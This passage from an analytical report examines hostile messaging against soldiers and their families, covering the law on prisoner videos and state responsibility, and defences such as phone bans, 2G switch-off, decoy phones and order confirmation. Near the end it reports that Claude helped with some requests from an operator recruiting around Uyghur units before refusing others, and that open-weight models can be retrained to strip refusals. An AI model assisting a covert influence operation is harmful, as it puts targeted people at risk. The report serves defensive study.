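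Some American scholars are more permissive. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general, thinks that the captor's intention and the context should determine whether showing a prisoner is lawful. He defended Pakistan's 2019 release of a video in which a captured Indian pilot drank tea and said that his captors were treating him professionally. VanLandingham (2023) treats the ICRC as only one of several sources of interpretation. Brown considers Dunlap's position a minority view and warns that a test based on intention is easy to abuse. Even Dunlap writes that prisoners "should not be propaganda tools", which makes it hard to use his argument to defend a surrender appeal.

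A private message is a harder case. If captors send a prisoner's video only to his best friend, they have not clearly exposed him to the public, though the friend may forward it. But the Convention also protects prisoners from violence and intimidation, so captors may not force him to make the recording. Prisoners have a right to write to their families, which makes a letter home very different from a call to the prisoner's platoon scripted by his captors.

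Captors also may not demand anything in return for treating prisoners humanely. Russia's intelligence services reportedly offer to treat prisoners well in return for their relatives' help. Russia already owes prisoners that treatment, so the offer implies a threat to mistreat them if the relatives refuse.

Deepfakes let captors use a prisoner in propaganda without his cooperation. Kallberg, Arnold and colleagues warn in *POWs in the Age of the Internet* that captors could manipulate recordings of real prisoners for this purpose. Kallberg and Hamilton add in *US military must prepare for POW concerns in the deepfake era* that captors could also manipulate the prisoners themselves by showing them deepfakes. For example, they might show a prisoner a fake confession by his commander.

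Article 13 dates from 1949 and does not mention fakes, but it should cover a deepfake of a real prisoner. Viewers will still recognise him, and he and his family may suffer for words he never spoke. An invented prisoner has no dignity or family to protect, so the ordinary rules on deceiving the enemy would apply. Captors can reduce the legal problem by blurring a real prisoner's face and altering his voice, but his comrades would then no longer know who was speaking.

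### When does a state answer for a group like Handala?

A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, even when they use a false name. If Handala is just a name that officers of Iran's intelligence ministry use, Iran is responsible for everything they send. The Justice Department's description of the group's websites supports the view that the ministry is behind Handala. However, PBS's *Shaky ceasefire unlikely to stop cyberattacks from Iran-linked hackers for long* described Handala in April 2026 as a network that "operates independently of Tehran".

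If Handala is a separate group, Iran's responsibility depends on how closely it directed or controlled the group, and courts disagree about how much control is enough. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice required effective control over the specific operation. The Yugoslavia tribunal later accepted overall control over an organised armed group, a looser test. Under the stricter test, holding Iran responsible for the threats in Bahrain would require proof that the ministry directed that operation, and paying for Handala's servers would not be enough.

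A state can also break the law by encouraging a group it doesn't control. The same 1986 judgment covered a manual on psychological operations that the CIA had supplied to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The manual discussed shooting civilians who tried to leave a town and "neutralising" judges. The court found that by supplying it, the United States had encouraged the Contras to break the law of armed conflict, though it did not hold the United States responsible for everything they did.

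This matters for Handala because it has asked others to use violence. According to the Justice Department, on or about 1 March 2026 someone emailed two people from an account the group used to threaten Iranian dissidents and journalists. The sender claimed to have given the recipients' addresses to a Mexican drug cartel and to have offered $250,000 for killing and beheading them. If the ministry was behind the offer, Iran could be responsible for encouraging murder even if it had no control over the cartel.

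Katz's *Liar's war* (2021) observes that even a generous standard of control is unlikely to cover disinformation. If a state spreads a lie about someone and a stranger then attacks that person, the attack is therefore unlikely to count as the state's own act, although the state may still be responsible for encouraging it.

The same tests apply to Israel. In *Non-State Cyber Actors in the 12-Day War*, Corn (2025) examines Predatory Sparrow, a group that claimed to have destroyed the data of Iran's Bank Sepah in June 2025. Corn finds the evidence that Israel helps or controls the group "at best inconclusive", though many observers think it does. By one estimate he cites, more than 170 hacking groups were targeting Israel around that time and 55 were targeting Iran, so investigators would have to examine each group's links to a state separately.

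### Which rules apply in peacetime?

A ceasefire does not necessarily end an armed conflict. Corn thought Israel and Iran were probably still in an armed conflict after their June 2025 ceasefire, because there had been no general close of military operations. By the same reasoning, the law of armed conflict probably still covered the Bahrain threats, which came after the April 2026 ceasefire.

Russia and the United States were not at war when Russian hackers allegedly sent threats to five American military wives in 2015, and Poland was not at war when AI-generated videos of its soldiers spread in July 2026. Four other bodies of law could apply to such cases.

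| Law | What it protects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | A state's territory and government functions | States disagree about whether it is a binding rule of its own in cyberspace |
| Non-intervention | A state's freedom to make its own choices, such as where to station troops | The sender must coerce the state |
| Human rights | Privacy, freedom of thought and other individual rights | A state may owe nothing to people outside its jurisdiction |
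| Domestic criminal law | People within the country, from threats, hacking and incitement | The suspects are usually abroad |

The rule of sovereignty applies most clearly when the sender or its equipment physically enters a country. Flying a drone with a fake phone mast across a border would violate the other state's airspace, whatever texts it sent. A Facebook message from abroad is much harder to classify. Britain has said it does not recognise a separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, while France has said that breaking into its systems can violate its sovereignty.

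The ban on intervention would not have helped the five wives much either, since the senders demanded nothing from them or the US government. The ban would apply more clearly to a campaign that threatened thousands of families until a government withdrew its troops.

The main obstacle to applying human rights law is distance. Courts have traditionally asked whether a state controlled the territory or physically held the person, and Russia did neither in Colorado. Some scholars argue that a state's power to affect someone's rights from afar should be enough for the law to apply. If they are right, reading a soldier's private messages would be a fairly clear interference with privacy. Freedom of thought is harder to apply. The law protects it absolutely, but ordinary persuasion does not violate it, and there is no settled test for when personalized manipulation does.

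Criminal law deals with individual threats much more directly. In England, threatening one person with the death of another is an offence if the sender intends the recipient to believe the threat, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Threatening a single soldier with his wife's death would be enough. California's law requires the threat to cause sustained fear, but neither law requires it to frighten a population.

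War complicates prosecution because a state may not normally prosecute enemy soldiers for lawful acts of war, though Corn notes that civilian hackers do not have this immunity. The state also has to catch the people it wants to prosecute. The US seizure of Handala's websites in March 2026 did not stop the group from threatening Americans in Bahrain the next month.

### Are new rules needed?

In *Liar's war*, Katz argues that treating wartime disinformation as a permissible ruse does not account for the harm it can do to civilians, such as exposing them to revenge attacks, causing severe mental suffering or depriving them of information they need to survive. He describes the existing protections as a "patchwork" with many gaps and calls for further work to clarify them.

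Wofford (2025), a student editor at Georgetown University's law school, makes a more specific proposal in a short article, *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations*. States would ban information operations that target civilians and "threaten their survival" if the danger was excessive compared with the expected benefit to the war effort. That benefit could be political, such as weakening international support for the enemy. The ban would not cover operations that caused only stress, irritation or inconvenience.

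The new rule would work best against lies such as the false evacuation maps that circulated in Kharkiv in 2024, but it would do less for soldiers' families. A state could argue that a false death notice causes only stress, and a threat to bomb a house does not endanger anyone's survival unless somebody intends to carry it out. The balancing test is also risky because the existing ban on terror has no exception for terror that helps win a war, and a state might cite the new rule to argue for one.

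Brown thinks the existing rules are generally adequate but that lawyers lack modern guidance on applying them. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha likewise show that those rules already limit operations on any communication channel. Some of the guidance may come from technology companies. In April 2022 Twitter, now X, said it would ask government-linked accounts to remove posts that it thought violated the protection of prisoners. Such a policy can limit public videos, but the company would not see a clip that a captor sent over WhatsApp.

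The existing rules seem adequate for prisoners, where the main problem is that states ignore them. They offer weaker protection against a threat to one soldier's family. States could close that gap by agreeing that any threat of unlawful violence against a combatant's relatives is illegal, however few people it reaches. The ban on threatening to take no prisoners, which applies even to a bluff, is a precedent. Such a rule would restrict armies less than a general ban on disinformation, because carrying out these threats is already illegal. But states that find the threats useful would still have a reason to refuse, and the rule would not apply in peacetime.

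## What can armed forces do to protect their people?

Armed forces have cheap and fairly dependable defences against mass texts and forged orders. Their defences are weaker against a threat that includes a soldier's real home address, and weakest against a stranger who spends months befriending a soldier. Most of the evidence comes from civilians or from reasoning about how operations work. No published trial seems to have tested these defences on troops while an enemy was messaging them.

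### Taking phones away

A phone ban keeps soldiers from receiving threats on their phones. It also keeps them from posting photographs or carrying a device that can track them around the base, which usually worries commanders more.

In January 2020 the US Army sent about 3,500 paratroopers of the 82nd Airborne Division to the Middle East at short notice and told them to leave their phones and other personal devices behind. A spokesman said this was for operational security, according to Joe.My.God.'s *Newly Deployed Troops Told To Leave Phones Behind* (2020), which quotes Insider and CNN. He said the division would set up call centres at some point so that soldiers could phone home. But a ban on soldiers' phones doesn't stop people from targeting their families' phones. The same month, the division had to warn the paratroopers' families about "menacing" messages on social media.

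American commanders considered a similar step in the summer of 2026. Aaj TV's *US military may require some troops in Mideast to surrender cell phones* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two sources who said some troops in Jordan expected to lose their phones within days. A third source said confiscation was under consideration but not certain. The reason was footage of Iranian strikes, not hostile messages. One video that Admiral Brad Cooper complained about came from a service member's smart glasses, which a rule on phones alone would not have covered. A Pentagon official would not tell Fox News whether anyone had ordered troops to hand over their phones, according to Daily Wire's *Iran’s Latest Weapon* (2026).

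The news worried some families, who were already reading Iranian claims of deadly strikes and relied on occasional messages to know that their relatives were alive. Straight Arrow News' *Troops are posting videos of Iran strikes* adds that confiscation could cut off a source of unfiltered information about the dangers troops face. Confiscation would also stop soldiers from calling home, which is the quickest way to discover that a threat is false.

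A law that Vladimir Putin signed in August 2024 allows Russian soldiers in the war zone to be detained for ten days for carrying a phone or similar device that can record video or connect to the internet. Russian military bloggers protested that troops needed these devices to fly drones, navigate and direct artillery, and legislators exempted devices used for combat tasks before passing the law. The exemption makes the ban a much weaker defence against messages, because a phone used to direct artillery can also receive threats.

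A ban would harm Ukraine even more, because its military relies heavily on apps such as Signal. Ukrainian soldiers have also ignored bans before. At Debaltseve, Viktor Kovalenko's commanders repeatedly forbade phones, but the men kept using them to talk to their relatives.

A ban on personal phones therefore makes most sense when it lasts only a few hours or days. American forces already prohibit personal devices on sensitive missions and inside classified facilities, but many troops at established overseas bases are allowed to keep theirs. Issuing secure phones is only a partial alternative. Michael Stokes, a former CIA official whose company sells secure communications, told the Financial Times that government employees often use their own phones instead, or carry both.

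### Leaving less for senders to find

The US Navy responded to the threats of 2026 mainly with advice. In April the Department of the Navy gave sailors, marines and their families a list of 15 steps, most of which make people harder to identify or their accounts harder to steal. It told them to remove personal details from search results, set social media to the strictest privacy level, and ask friends to limit posts about them. It also told them to change their passwords, turn on multi-factor authentication, and stop apps from using the location, camera or microphone unnecessarily. If they got a suspicious message about the war, it told them not to reply or click on anything in it.

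In August the Department of the Navy told people to remove anything online that could identify their connection to the service. Slayton (2026), in *Sailors and Marines advised to hide military ties on social media*, points out that the April advice had not asked for this. It is a lot to ask of military spouses, who often rely on each other for support during a deployment and find each other because these connections are visible online.

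The German university phishing experiment gives a rough idea of how much removing personal information could help. Personalized emails got clicks from 10.4 percent of recipients, while employees with public information online who got generic emails clicked at rates between 3.3 and 7.6 percent. If a soldier removed enough information that an attacker could send only generic messages, the risk might therefore fall by between about a quarter and two-thirds. But clicking on an email is very different from obeying a threat, and removing information now doesn't erase copies that somebody has already made.

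People also don't always follow the advice. In December 2025 CENTCOM told troops in the Middle East to turn off location features when they didn't need them, and on 28 February 2026 it imposed its strictest controls. In August, Sky News reported that public data from the fitness app Strava revealed the routes and habits of troops and contractors, including at sites in Bahrain and Jordan that Iran had attacked. Some of the runs may have predated the strictest controls, but the records were still online.

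Advertising identifiers are easier to deal with, because an administrator can switch them off on every phone the military issues. The services had done this by September 2026, but personal phones remain the owner's responsibility. In May, Wyden (2026) and 13 other members of Congress urged the Pentagon to require personnel to disable the identifier on any personal phone they took onto a base or an overseas deployment. They also wanted the military's unclassified devices to have browsers that block advertising trackers. Both measures cost very little, but neither would remove a phone number from a list an adversary already has.

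Nobody in the Pentagon seems to be clearly in charge of the problem. GAO's *Information Environment* (2025), the audit that found sailors' details in family support groups, reports that a mission assurance official deferred responsibility to the chief information officer's office, where another official deferred it to the intelligence and security office. Officials admitted that the department had left the risk to individual units, for example to the commander of a ship about to sail.

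The auditors looked at ten military services and agencies and found that only the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had done all four kinds of security assessment the rules require. The Navy had done none of these assessments, which it blamed on a lack of resources. Six months later, its people received the threats in Bahrain. The Pentagon fully accepted 11 of the auditors' 12 recommendations and partly accepted the other.

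### Switching off 2G and filtering networks

The mass texts of the Donbas war probably came from cell-site simulators, which take advantage of 2G networks not having to prove their identity to phones. Such texts are much harder to send to a phone that refuses 2G. Android phones have had a setting to turn off 2G since 2021, and Apple's Lockdown Mode, an optional high-security setting, also turns it off. The Navy's 15 steps include turning off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth when they aren't in use, but not turning off 2G.

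Switching off 2G is free, but it does much more to stop the text than to hide the soldier, because a simulator can still collect subscriber numbers from many 4G phones. The soldier also loses service in areas with only 2G coverage, and may lose it elsewhere if the enemy jams the newer networks.

Phone companies can also filter traffic on their networks. Gulf operators blocked the wave of tracking queries about American phones early in the Iran war, and companies can stop bulk texts with forged sender names in much the same way. But texts from a simulator bypass the real network, and phone companies can't read WhatsApp messages. American forces abroad also depend on foreign operators, which they can't simply order to install better firewalls.

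### Limits on selling soldiers' data

Laws against selling military personnel's data hinder an operation at its start, when the sender is looking for names, phone numbers and weaknesses. They matter most for personalized threats and false friendships, because a sender who broadcasts to everyone near the front doesn't need this data.

In the United States, a 2024 act and a Justice Department rule already restrict such sales. The FTC also sent warning letters to 13 brokers in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026), but the letters carry no penalty unless enforcement follows.

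The most obvious gap in the Justice Department rule is that middlemen can buy the data and pass it on. Pentagon policy officials told GAO that the rule would not restrict sales within the United States, or sales abroad to buyers with no ties to the countries it covers. The rule does require American brokers to make foreign buyers agree by contract not to pass the data on to those countries. But an intelligence service's front company in a third country could easily sign such a contract and pass the data on anyway.

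Members of Congress have proposed ways to close this gap. In April 2025 Senator Bill Cassidy introduced a bill against resale through brokers in non-adversarial countries (Office of Senator Bill Cassidy, *Cassidy Introduced Bill to Further Protect Military Servicemembers’ Data*, 2025). The bill was referred to committee the same day, and an unofficial tracker shows no action since (Congress Docket, *Protecting Military Servicemembers Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2025*, 2025). In July 2025 Senators Wyden, Lummis and Cotton proposed an amendment to change the list of countries that the 2024 act covers (Congressional Record, 2025). The list had not changed when the FTC wrote to brokers seven months later.

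Some protection comes from the states. In January 2026 California opened a platform that lets residents ask all registered data brokers to delete their information with one request, as Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026) reports. Wyden and his colleagues want the Pentagon to enrol every member of the armed forces who lives there, though this would not protect those who live in other states.

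Lawfare's more basic criticism is that privacy law lets each person object to the sale of their own data, while a foreign buyer can learn about a base from the combined data of everyone on it. If nine sailors in ten opt out, the tenth sailor's phone still shows where the ship is. Individual deletion does help against messages, because a sender needs a particular person's number. The benefit grows slowly, as old lists go out of date and nobody can legally replace them.

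### Decoy phones with AI personalities

In September 2026 the Pentagon invited small companies to design a device that fills an area with the signals of fictional people. Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026) reports that each device should imitate at least two people, and eventually four or more. It should weigh less than two pounds and run for up to 36 hours. The Pentagon wants a team version about the size of a Wi-Fi router and a personal one the size of a puck.

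The fake people would produce realistic metadata, such as locations and device identifiers, but would not necessarily chat with anyone. An adversary who watches phones around a base can learn its routine and then look for changes, such as a sudden silence before a mission. Decoys that kept to the usual routine could hide that silence. The Pentagon wants the decoys to defeat basic traffic analysis at first, and eventually behaviour tracking by advanced AI.

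The idea has worked before. In 1941 Japan used decoy radio signals to convince American analysts that its fleet was still at home while it sailed for Pearl Harbor. But a modern adversary can compare several kinds of data, and a fake person with no friends, purchases or past may stand out. The Pentagon had asked only for designs, with a prototype to follow later, so there is no evidence yet that the devices would fool anyone.

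Even a perfect decoy would mostly help hide soldiers' locations and would do little to stop an enemy from contacting them. Someone who already has a marine's phone number can still message him, no matter how many simulated marines surround him. Armed forces also need to place decoys carefully, because an enemy who mistakes them for a real unit may fire on people nearby.

### Training and inoculation

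In the defence act for 2021, Congress required the Pentagon to train service members and civilian staff about foreign influence campaigns that target them and their families, including on social media. The Navy also requires everyone with access to its networks to take a yearly cybersecurity course. According to the Navy newsletter MyNavyHR (2026), the deadline was 1 September, and people who missed it might lose their accounts.

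Setting a deadline for training lets armed forces check who took the course, but not who would recognise a hostile message. Of the 36 training documents GAO collected, 24 covered the digital traces that people leave. About four in five of those 24 dealt with operations security (keeping an enemy from working out military plans). None came from training on insider threats, where one might expect advice about a stranger who spends months gaining a soldier's trust.

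Large civilian studies give little reason to expect routine courses to help much. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent fake phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of an American hospital system over eight months. Trained employees failed only 1.7 percent less often than untrained ones. How recently people had taken their annual course made no significant difference.

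Inoculation is a more specific kind of training, in which people see a weakened example of manipulation and have the trick explained, so that they recognise it later. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of short inoculation videos shown as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day of watching, viewers were about 5 percent better at identifying a manipulation technique than people who had not seen the videos. The effect is small, but showing people a 90-second video is very cheap.

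The effect of inoculation training wears off. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) tested a game in which players learn manipulation techniques by using them. The benefit lasted at least three months when players were retested regularly, but without the retests it was no longer detectable after two months. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), a set of experiments with more than 11,000 people, found that the effect of text and video inoculation could last a month and that reminders extended it. A soldier who takes a course once a year without reminders would therefore go most of the year without its benefit.

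Researchers also disagree about what inoculation teaches people. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on two inoculation games and found that players had become more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones, but no better at telling true from false. An army may want soldiers to be more suspicious of messages from unknown numbers, but it would be dangerous if they also began to doubt genuine orders to withdraw.

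Armies can avoid some of this problem by warning soldiers about a specific message instead of manipulation in general. In March 2022, Ukraine's government told soldiers to expect a fake surrender announcement from Zelensky, and one later appeared. A commander whose unit may soon be surrounded could likewise say, "You will get texts claiming I have run away. I will be on this radio channel." The warning takes a minute to give, and soldiers need to remember it for only a few days.

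A warning of this kind should help much less against a personal threat, since fear for a child does not depend on a false argument. Trainers can still make soldiers less likely to assume that a sender who knows their address must be able to attack it, most simply by telling them that researchers bought thousands of service members' home addresses for less than 35 cents each.

Families need the same information. In September 2025 the nonprofit We the Veterans & Military Families launched Homefront Sentinel, a series of public service announcements about how foreign adversaries and criminals use generative AI. *That's not a real soldier* (Shane, 2025) reports that every person in one scene of the campaign's video was computer-generated, so viewers experience the deception as well as hear about it. The campaign, part of a wider effort against identity theft and financial fraud, should help families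 spot impostors, but it is less relevant to a threat from somebody who admits to being the enemy.

### Confirming orders by a second channel

A forged order only works if soldiers act on it before they find out it is false. If a unit won't withdraw until someone confirms the order by military radio, by password or in person, an enemy who fakes a text, clones a voice or hijacks a Signal account would have to control the confirmation channel at the same time.

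A second source helps only if people have to consult it before they act, as an experiment that NATO ran in late 2025 shows. Experienced military planners worked through a fictional crisis with accurate intelligence reports and one fabricated news video. They repeatedly followed the video and ordered military action against the fictional region, according to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*. The account, which gives no figures, comes from Reality Defender, the company that made the video and sells deepfake detection. The company concluded that the military urgently needs automated detection, although the planners already had better information in front of them.

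Confirmation costs time. Suppose that *f* is the chance that an order is forged, *H* is the harm of obeying a forgery, and *D* is the harm of delaying a genuine order. If a check always exposes a forgery, it is worth making when

*f* × *H* > (1 − *f*) × *D*

If obeying a false order to retreat would be ten times as harmful as a short delay, the unit should check whenever more than one order in eleven is likely to be false. Nobody at the front can calculate the share of false orders, but the formula suggests that soldiers should confirm any order to retreat, surrender or cease fire that arrives on a personal phone. They needn't confirm routine messages, such as those about meal times.

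The enemy may well jam the second channel just before sending a forged order, leaving soldiers unable to confirm it. Units therefore need to agree beforehand what to do if they can't confirm an order. A rule to hold the position defeats a forged order to retreat, but it may also trap soldiers whose commander really did order them out.

Soldiers can protect their group chats by checking which devices are linked to their accounts. Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram all show this list, and checking it takes a few seconds. A unit can also remove a captured or missing soldier from its chat at once, since the enemy may have his phone and be able to read the messages. This seems harsh if he has only lost his phone, but his comrades can add him again when he turns up.

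### Reporting without punishment

Armies can't see most private messages unless the recipients report them. One report of a mass text lets a commander warn the whole unit, and several reports of threats let investigators compare wording, phone numbers and links. Reporting matters most when a soldier has been drawn into a false friendship, because a comrade or investigator who isn't emotionally attached may notice signs of deception that the soldier misses.

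A February 2025 notice from the US Department of the Navy requires personnel to report possible contact with foreign intelligence services. If no counterintelligence staff are available, personnel must tell a supervisor or security officer, who has up to 72 hours to pass the report on. That may be quick enough for a suspicious job offer, but not for a message warning of a missile attack that night. The August 2026 notice tells people to report threats immediately and lists a 24-hour duty desk and an app that accepts anonymous reports.

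The instructions are also somewhat inconsistent. In April the Navy told people to forward suspicious messages about the war to their unit's IT department, while the other two notices direct them mainly to the Naval Criminal Investigative Service. A single phone number would be more useful to a frightened spouse who has no IT department.

None of the three notices promises leniency to someone who has already answered, sent photographs or opened a file. That person has the most useful information and the strongest reason to hide it. A false friend can exploit this by threatening to tell the soldier's commander, but the threat is much weaker if the soldier knows that reporting early will bring help instead of a reprimand. A promise of leniency could cover embarrassing conduct and minor breaches of the rules, but not selling secrets, which an army has to be able to prosecute.

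Phone bans make it harder for soldiers to report enemy messages. A Russian soldier who gets a threat on a forbidden phone would have to admit an offence to report it. An army that bans phones therefore learns less about what the enemy is sending, unless it overlooks the phone when a soldier reports a message.

### Helping threatened families

Pentagon security officials told GAO that they had seen adversaries target family members during deployments, and that this had harmed the mission. Families are also the group military defences cover least. They use their own phones, have no commander to reassure them, and often live hundreds of miles from the base.

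The services run family readiness groups, which teach relatives about online security, but GAO investigators still found families sharing photographs and details of messages from deployed sailors in online support groups. Closing such groups would be a mistake, because a wife who can ask thirty others whether they got the same threat will quickly learn that it was a mass mailing. Checking who belongs to each group would reduce the risk while keeping that benefit.

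Families can learn to dismiss some messages because of how they arrive. The US military normally sends uniformed officers to tell the closest relatives in person that a service member has died, so a text announcing a death is not an official notification. A relative who knows this can call the unit before calling the soldier, which would interrupt the sequence that Liam Collins described. Ukraine would find this harder to adopt during a large war, when bad news often arrives informally first.

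When a threat includes the family's correct address, the soldier needs practical help. Someone has to judge whether the sender could carry out the threat, tell the local police, and if necessary find the family temporary housing. The soldier also needs to know that this is being done. In the earlier calculation, protecting the home lowers the chance of a successful attack if the soldier stays, which gives the soldier less reason to leave. This help costs much more than a training video, and an army could not provide it to thousands of families at once.

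American protection currently favours important people. Under its policy, the Pentagon provides digital protection for officials it designates as high-risk, and a 2016 law lets it give cybersecurity help to personnel in positions highly vulnerable to attack. In their May letter, Wyden and his colleagues asked who had received that help and whether it worked. The people threatened in 2015 and 2026 included military wives and ordinary sailors, who probably wouldn't qualify.

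### What platforms and AI developers can block

Messaging companies can close hostile accounts, limit how many strangers a new account may contact, and warn users about unknown senders. In 2025, after Google researchers described how Russian operatives tricked people into linking the operatives' devices to their own Signal accounts, Signal released updates to make this harder. Such updates protect every user, including soldiers who never attended a course.

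Closing accounts is less effective against a group with allies. When Telegram suspends a Handala channel, other pro-Russian and pro-Iranian hackers quickly promote its replacement. Ensar Seker of SOC Radar told Rempfer that building and publicising a new channel used to take weeks. Takedowns in the NATO exercise also missed the closed groups where researchers questioned soldiers, partly because outsiders couldn't see them. WhatsApp has a similar problem because its messages are encrypted. The company can see that an account writes to many strangers, but it can't read the threats unless a recipient reports them.

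AI developers can ban users, warn the people at risk and have their models refuse to write threats. Anthropic and OpenAI have banned accounts involved in covert operations. Claude refused some requests from the operator who was recruiting around Uyghur units in Syria, but it had already helped with others. A request to translate a friendly message or summarise a public profile looks harmless on its own, so the developer often has to recognise the operation from a long pattern of use.

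These controls work only on the company's own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it privately. The developer can't see the conversations or cut off the user, and users can train the model further to remove its refusals. Chinese influence operators already run models locally.

Controls on commercial models still have some value, because they deny the best systems to senders who lack the skill to run their own and sometimes expose an operation before it reaches anyone. But a military intelligence service can manage without commercial models, and the threat sent to Bahrain was short enough for one person to write in a few minutes.

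### Which defences help against which message?

The table compares how well each defence works against the three kinds of operation. There are few direct measurements of this, so the judgments are based mainly on which step of an operation each defence interrupts.

| Defence | Mass text | Personal threat | Months-long false friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone ban | Strong while it lasts | Protects the soldier's phone, not the family's | Interrupts contact, which can resume later |
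| Refusing 2G | Strong against fake masts | None | None |
| Less public data, limits on sales | None | Moderate, but slow | Moderate, because the soldier is harder to select |
| Decoy phones | Little | Little | None |
| Advance warning | Strong if the content is predictable | Weak to moderate | Moderate before trust develops, weak afterwards |
| Confirming by a second channel | Strong against forged orders | Helps check whether others got the same message | Helps check the person's identity |
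| Reporting without punishment | Lets commanders warn the unit | Needed before anyone can help | Probably the most useful |
| Family support | Little | Strong for the families it reaches | Little |
| Platform and AI controls | None against fake masts | Moderate after a report | Moderate if the sender runs many accounts |

An army worried about mass texts could set up most of its defences in an afternoon by turning off 2G on soldiers' phones, warning troops what to expect, and agreeing on a way to confirm an order to withdraw, such as a password. Generative AI hardly changes this, because better writing doesn't help a forger who lacks the password.

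Responding to personal threats takes longer and costs more. Data laws and privacy settings can limit what future senders know, but a family whose address is already on a list needs somebody to assess the danger and, sometimes, to guard the house. Armies should probably spend less on teaching these families to spot AI, since a threat is just as frightening whether a person or an AI wrote it.

AI weakens existing defences most against false friendships. Soldiers could once look for bad grammar, stolen photographs or a refusal to appear on video, but AI now lets a sender avoid all three. Rules about actions will last longer than tips about appearances, because a soldier can follow them without working out whether the person messaging him is real. He can refuse to install an app from someone he has never met, leave unexpected food and drink alone, and tell a comrade where he is going before a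 first date. These rules would have helped against Hamas's dating apps, the methadone parcels and the attack in Zaporizhzhia.
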